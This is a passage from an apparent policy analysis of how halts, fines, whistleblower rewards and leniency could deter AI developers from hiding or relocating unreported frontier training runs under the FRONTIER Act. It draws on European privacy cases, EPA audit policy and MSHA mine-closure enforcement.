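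### Privacy orders and privacy fines

European privacy cases involve companies as rich as the leading AI developers, and in some cases the same ones. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. Within about four weeks, the order led OpenAI to expand its privacy notices, add an age check and give people a way to object to the use of their data for training. Service resumed on April 28. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, nearly 20 months after service resumed, and OpenAI contested the fine.

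In May 2023, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop sending European Facebook data to the United States within five months. The fine was about 1 per cent of Meta's revenue that year. The order could have cost Meta much more, because the company had warned investors that it might be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe without a lawful way to transfer data. In July, a new arrangement between the EU and the United States made the transfers lawful, so Meta never had to stop them.

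In Brazil too, Meta changed its plans within two months of a suspension backed by a daily fine of only about $9,000. These cases suggest that very rich companies care more about losing a market than about most fines. But regulators and users could see the products involved, so discovery was almost certain. The cases also show how companies react once an order arrives. Neither the power to suspend nor the power to fine had prevented the original disputes.

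### Hiding a run and reporting late

A severe penalty gives a developer more reason to hide a training run. Suppose a leading developer could cut the chance of discovery from 40 to 20 per cent by spending $5 million to split the work between data centres and limit how many staff knew the size of the run. Under the stronger version of the halt threat, this would reduce its expected losses by about $79 million. Large fines also encourage secrecy, but a developer trying to avoid a halt has to keep the run secret only until it ends.

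Employees make such a secret hard to keep if they can safely talk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act, points out that the bill contains none of the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft. The bill gives members of the public a confidential way to report a "critical safety incident", but the U.S. House text limits that term to events such as theft of a model's weights, loss of control and harm from a catastrophic risk. An ordinary unregistered run is none of these, so an employee who reported one this way might be using the wrong channel.

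Rewards for informants would also help. The SEC pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases with more than $1 million in sanctions. At those rates, an employee who informed on a company could receive at least $9 million from a $90 million fine, but nothing from a halt, which brings in no money. Fines can therefore make the threat of a halt more credible by giving employees a reason to report a run while it is still going.

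Personal liability works in a similar way, since it gives each employee who helps to hide a run something to lose. Under the FRONTIER Act, people who wilfully violate emergency orders could face prison and criminal fines of up to $1 million, according to PolicyRisk. The bill sets no such penalty for hiding a run.

A developer that has already missed its deadline is a harder problem. Suppose new managers discover on day 20 that nobody filed. If they say nothing, the developer's expected cost is $229 million, with $157 million from the possible halt and $72 million from the possible fine. If they come forward and the law requires a three-week halt, the developer loses $546 million for certain. The managers have a strong reason to keep quiet, even though they didn't cause the violation.

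The law can change this by treating late filers more leniently than those the agency catches. If the managers could file on day 20, keep training and pay $1 million for each late day, coming forward would cost $20 million. Filing on time would still be cheaper. The agency could review the report while training continued, with release banned until the review was finished.

American environmental law already works roughly like this. Under its audit policy, the Environmental Protection Agency can waive much of the penalty if a company discloses a violation, usually within 21 days of finding it, and corrects it. The agency can still take back any significant financial gain from breaking the law. Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if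 the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. The effect of recent enforcement suggests that leniency works best on companies that think they might get caught.

Leniency for developers that come forward works less well with a waiting period. A developer could deliberately skip the 30 days, file the next morning and apologise. Taking back the $780 million gain would remove the incentive to do this, but confessing would then cost more than staying silent, which has an expected cost of $229 million. A compromise is to require a pause of no more than eight days, which at $26 million a day would still cost less than silence. But even an eight-day pause would leave a deliberate offender 22 days ahead. The law would do better to reserve leniency for developers that can show they missed the deadline by accident, and to refuse it to anyone who has used it before.

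### Moving the run abroad

A developer might also train in another country. If renting chips there cost a tenth more, the move would add about $54 million to the $540 million computing bill. That increase is less than the $157 million expected cost of the halt, so on those figures alone, a leading developer would train abroad.

But the chips are only part of the company. An injunction binds the people and firms before the court, and in *Steele v. Bulova Watch Co.* (1952) the US Supreme Court let a federal judge order an American to stop infringing a trademark in Mexico. Before halting a foreign run, a court would have to decide that the reporting law covered it. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Court presumed that federal laws apply only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and held that a general mention of foreign commerce was not enough.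 The FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer contains a mention of this kind. However, its registration rule covers developing a model "in whole or in part", so engineers directing the run from California might bring it within the law. The rule also covers deployment, so a developer could not escape it and still sell the model to Americans.

Foreign companies with no American staff or assets are harder to reach. When Italy's data protection authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, but had little direct power over what the company did in China.

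An American developer has no good reason to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing abroad to avoid a few days of paperwork. Moving becomes more attractive if the report leads to long reviews or expensive conditions. Relocation is therefore a stronger objection to a licensing system than to a halt that ends when the developer files the report.

### Halts that are too drastic to use

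American mining law also shows that a severe power can go unused. Under the 1977 Mine Act, if MSHA finds that a mine has a "pattern of violations", inspectors must order miners out of the affected area each time they find another serious violation. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. That September, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) reported that the agency had never successfully used the power.

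The agency had taken 13 years to write rules for it, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA's pattern-of-violations program not working*. Those rules then required every appeal against the earlier violations to finish before inspectors could act, so an operator could delay a halt for years by contesting its citations. A rule like that would reduce h to zero for a developer with a 90-day run.

MSHA first put mines on pattern status in 2011. ISHN's *After 30 years MSHA brings out the heavy hammer* reports that of ten mines MSHA inspected after warning them, eight met their improvement targets and two received notices. The threat seems to have worked once operators believed in it, but without a comparison group, it is unclear how many of the eight would have improved anyway.

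Inspectors have used smaller halts more readily. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, a serious citation puts a mine on what amounts to 90 days' probation. If inspectors find another such violation during that time, they can order everyone out of the affected area except the people needed to fix it. Rowland's *MSHA orders temporary closure of coal mine* describes a Kentucky case in which inspectors closed 3,400 feet of roadways and the section where miners were working. The closure lasted two days, until the operator had corrected the violations.

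Deterrence depends as much on the courts and commissions that hear appeals as on the inspectors. *Mine Safety Penalty Structure and Enforcement Mechanisms of the Mine Act* (2014) warns that tougher enforcement will achieve little if the commission reviewing it keeps reversing orders or cutting penalties. Similarly, a statute that threatens long halts will not deter developers who know that judges refuse to order them.

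The threat of a halt could also deter lawful work. A developer planning a run of 9 × 10^25 operations might make it smaller for fear that a court would count later fine-tuning and stop it. That would be a loss if the developer had to give up a useful model to stay safely within the law. Under a reporting duty, however, the developer can file a precautionary notice and train as planned. The threat is more likely to deter lawful work if the duty is vague, or if a small mistake in a report counts as a failure to file.

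Graduated sanctions address most of these problems. In the 90-day run, the agency could send a notice on day 31 and give the developer five days to file. From day 36 the developer would owe $1 million a day, and if it still hadn't filed by day 40, the agency would ask a judge to halt the run. The judge would be more willing to stop a company that had ignored a warning than one that had just learned of its mistake.

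The threat would also be much stronger than before the run began, because the agency now knows about the run and the chance of discovery has risen from 40 to 100 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance that the judge agrees and an 80 per cent chance that the order arrives in time, h is 72 per cent. The expected cost of continued silence, before any fines, is then $393 million for the leading developer and $91 million for the one with no lead to lose. Either developer could avoid that cost with a few days of staff work.
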